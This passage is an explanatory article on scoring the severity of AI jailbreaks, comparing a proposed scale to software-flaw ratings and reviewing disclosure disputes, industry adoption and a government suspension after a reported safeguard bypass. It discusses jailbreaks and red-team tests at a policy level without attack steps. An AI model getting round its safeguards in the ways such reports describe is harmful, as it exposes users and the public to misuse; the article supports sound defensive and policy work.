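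### What happened with software flaws

Security teams have used a similar rating for about two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US government agencies long used these ratings to set deadlines for repairs. According to research cited by Resilient Cyber, choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A flaw rated severe may never attract an attacker, or may affect a computer that nobody outside the company can reach.

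A rating that predicts what attackers will do worked better than CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation that uses it can reduce risk by the same amount with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS requires. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced federal deadlines based on CVSS with a method that considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how exposed the affected system is. This experience with software flaws is probably the closest available evidence on whether ratings improve decisions. A common scale helped people talk about flaws, but they wasted much of their effort when they used it as the main basis for decisions.

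Jailbreak ratings could have the same problem. Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is very different from the same jailbreak of an AI agent that controls a company's servers, but the four criteria don't include what the model has access to. Unlike software companies, AI developers can search their own traffic for a reported jailbreak and count how many people use it. Including this count in the score would bring it closer to predicting harm.

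It also matters who assigns the score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his co-authors report that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are, set repair schedules alone and don't promise to act. Testers have an incentive to make their findings sound important, so neither side should settle the score alone. Resilient Cyber recommends that an independent body maintain the scale and favours OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader score for AI flaws. Its author is a founding member of that project, but the argument for independence applies whichever body is chosen.

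### Adoption since July

Anthropic appears to use the scale's terms in its own releases. Its documentation for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which leaves open whether testers found any at the high level just below. The company also planned to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, and to start fixing the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

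Ferreira describes a rating system that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November. It resembles three of Anthropic's four criteria. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum, so its proposal may well have been based on the July draft. That would give the scale broader support within the industry, but it would still belong to the companies whose models are being rated.

The government has been less open about how it decides. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but chose not to publish it. Companies and outside researchers therefore can't tell whether a jailbreak's severity affects the government's response, or what level of severity would lead to another suspension.

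Researchers could test whether ratings help by showing officials and company managers the same invented bypasses described in different ways. Some people would see only a block rate, others a severity level, and others a list of what each bypass does and doesn't make possible. If the researchers had decided beforehand how dangerous each bypass was, they could see which group made the best decisions about suspending the model. Artificial Analysis could run a similar test on the safety index it launched in December, which it says aims to help decision-makers choose between models.

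### False confidence or false alarm

Judging by the public evidence, the suspension was mostly a false alarm. Much weaker models could also find the flaws described in the Amazon report, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it attacked Fable 5 in July with the new classifier in place. The order may still have been reasonable on June 12, when officials couldn't be sure how far the bypass went. It became harder to justify with each day after the comparison with weaker models, unless the government had evidence it hasn't shared.

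There is less evidence of false confidence. Anthropic released a very capable model because it trusted its safeguards, but it said at launch that they couldn't be perfect, and no one has publicly linked the Amazon bypass to an attack. That trust may still have been misplaced, since neither the bounty programme nor FAR.AI's test shows what a skilled attacker could do given months. The clearer case of false confidence came after the suspension, when readers took a 99% block rate on one technique as a measure of the whole system.
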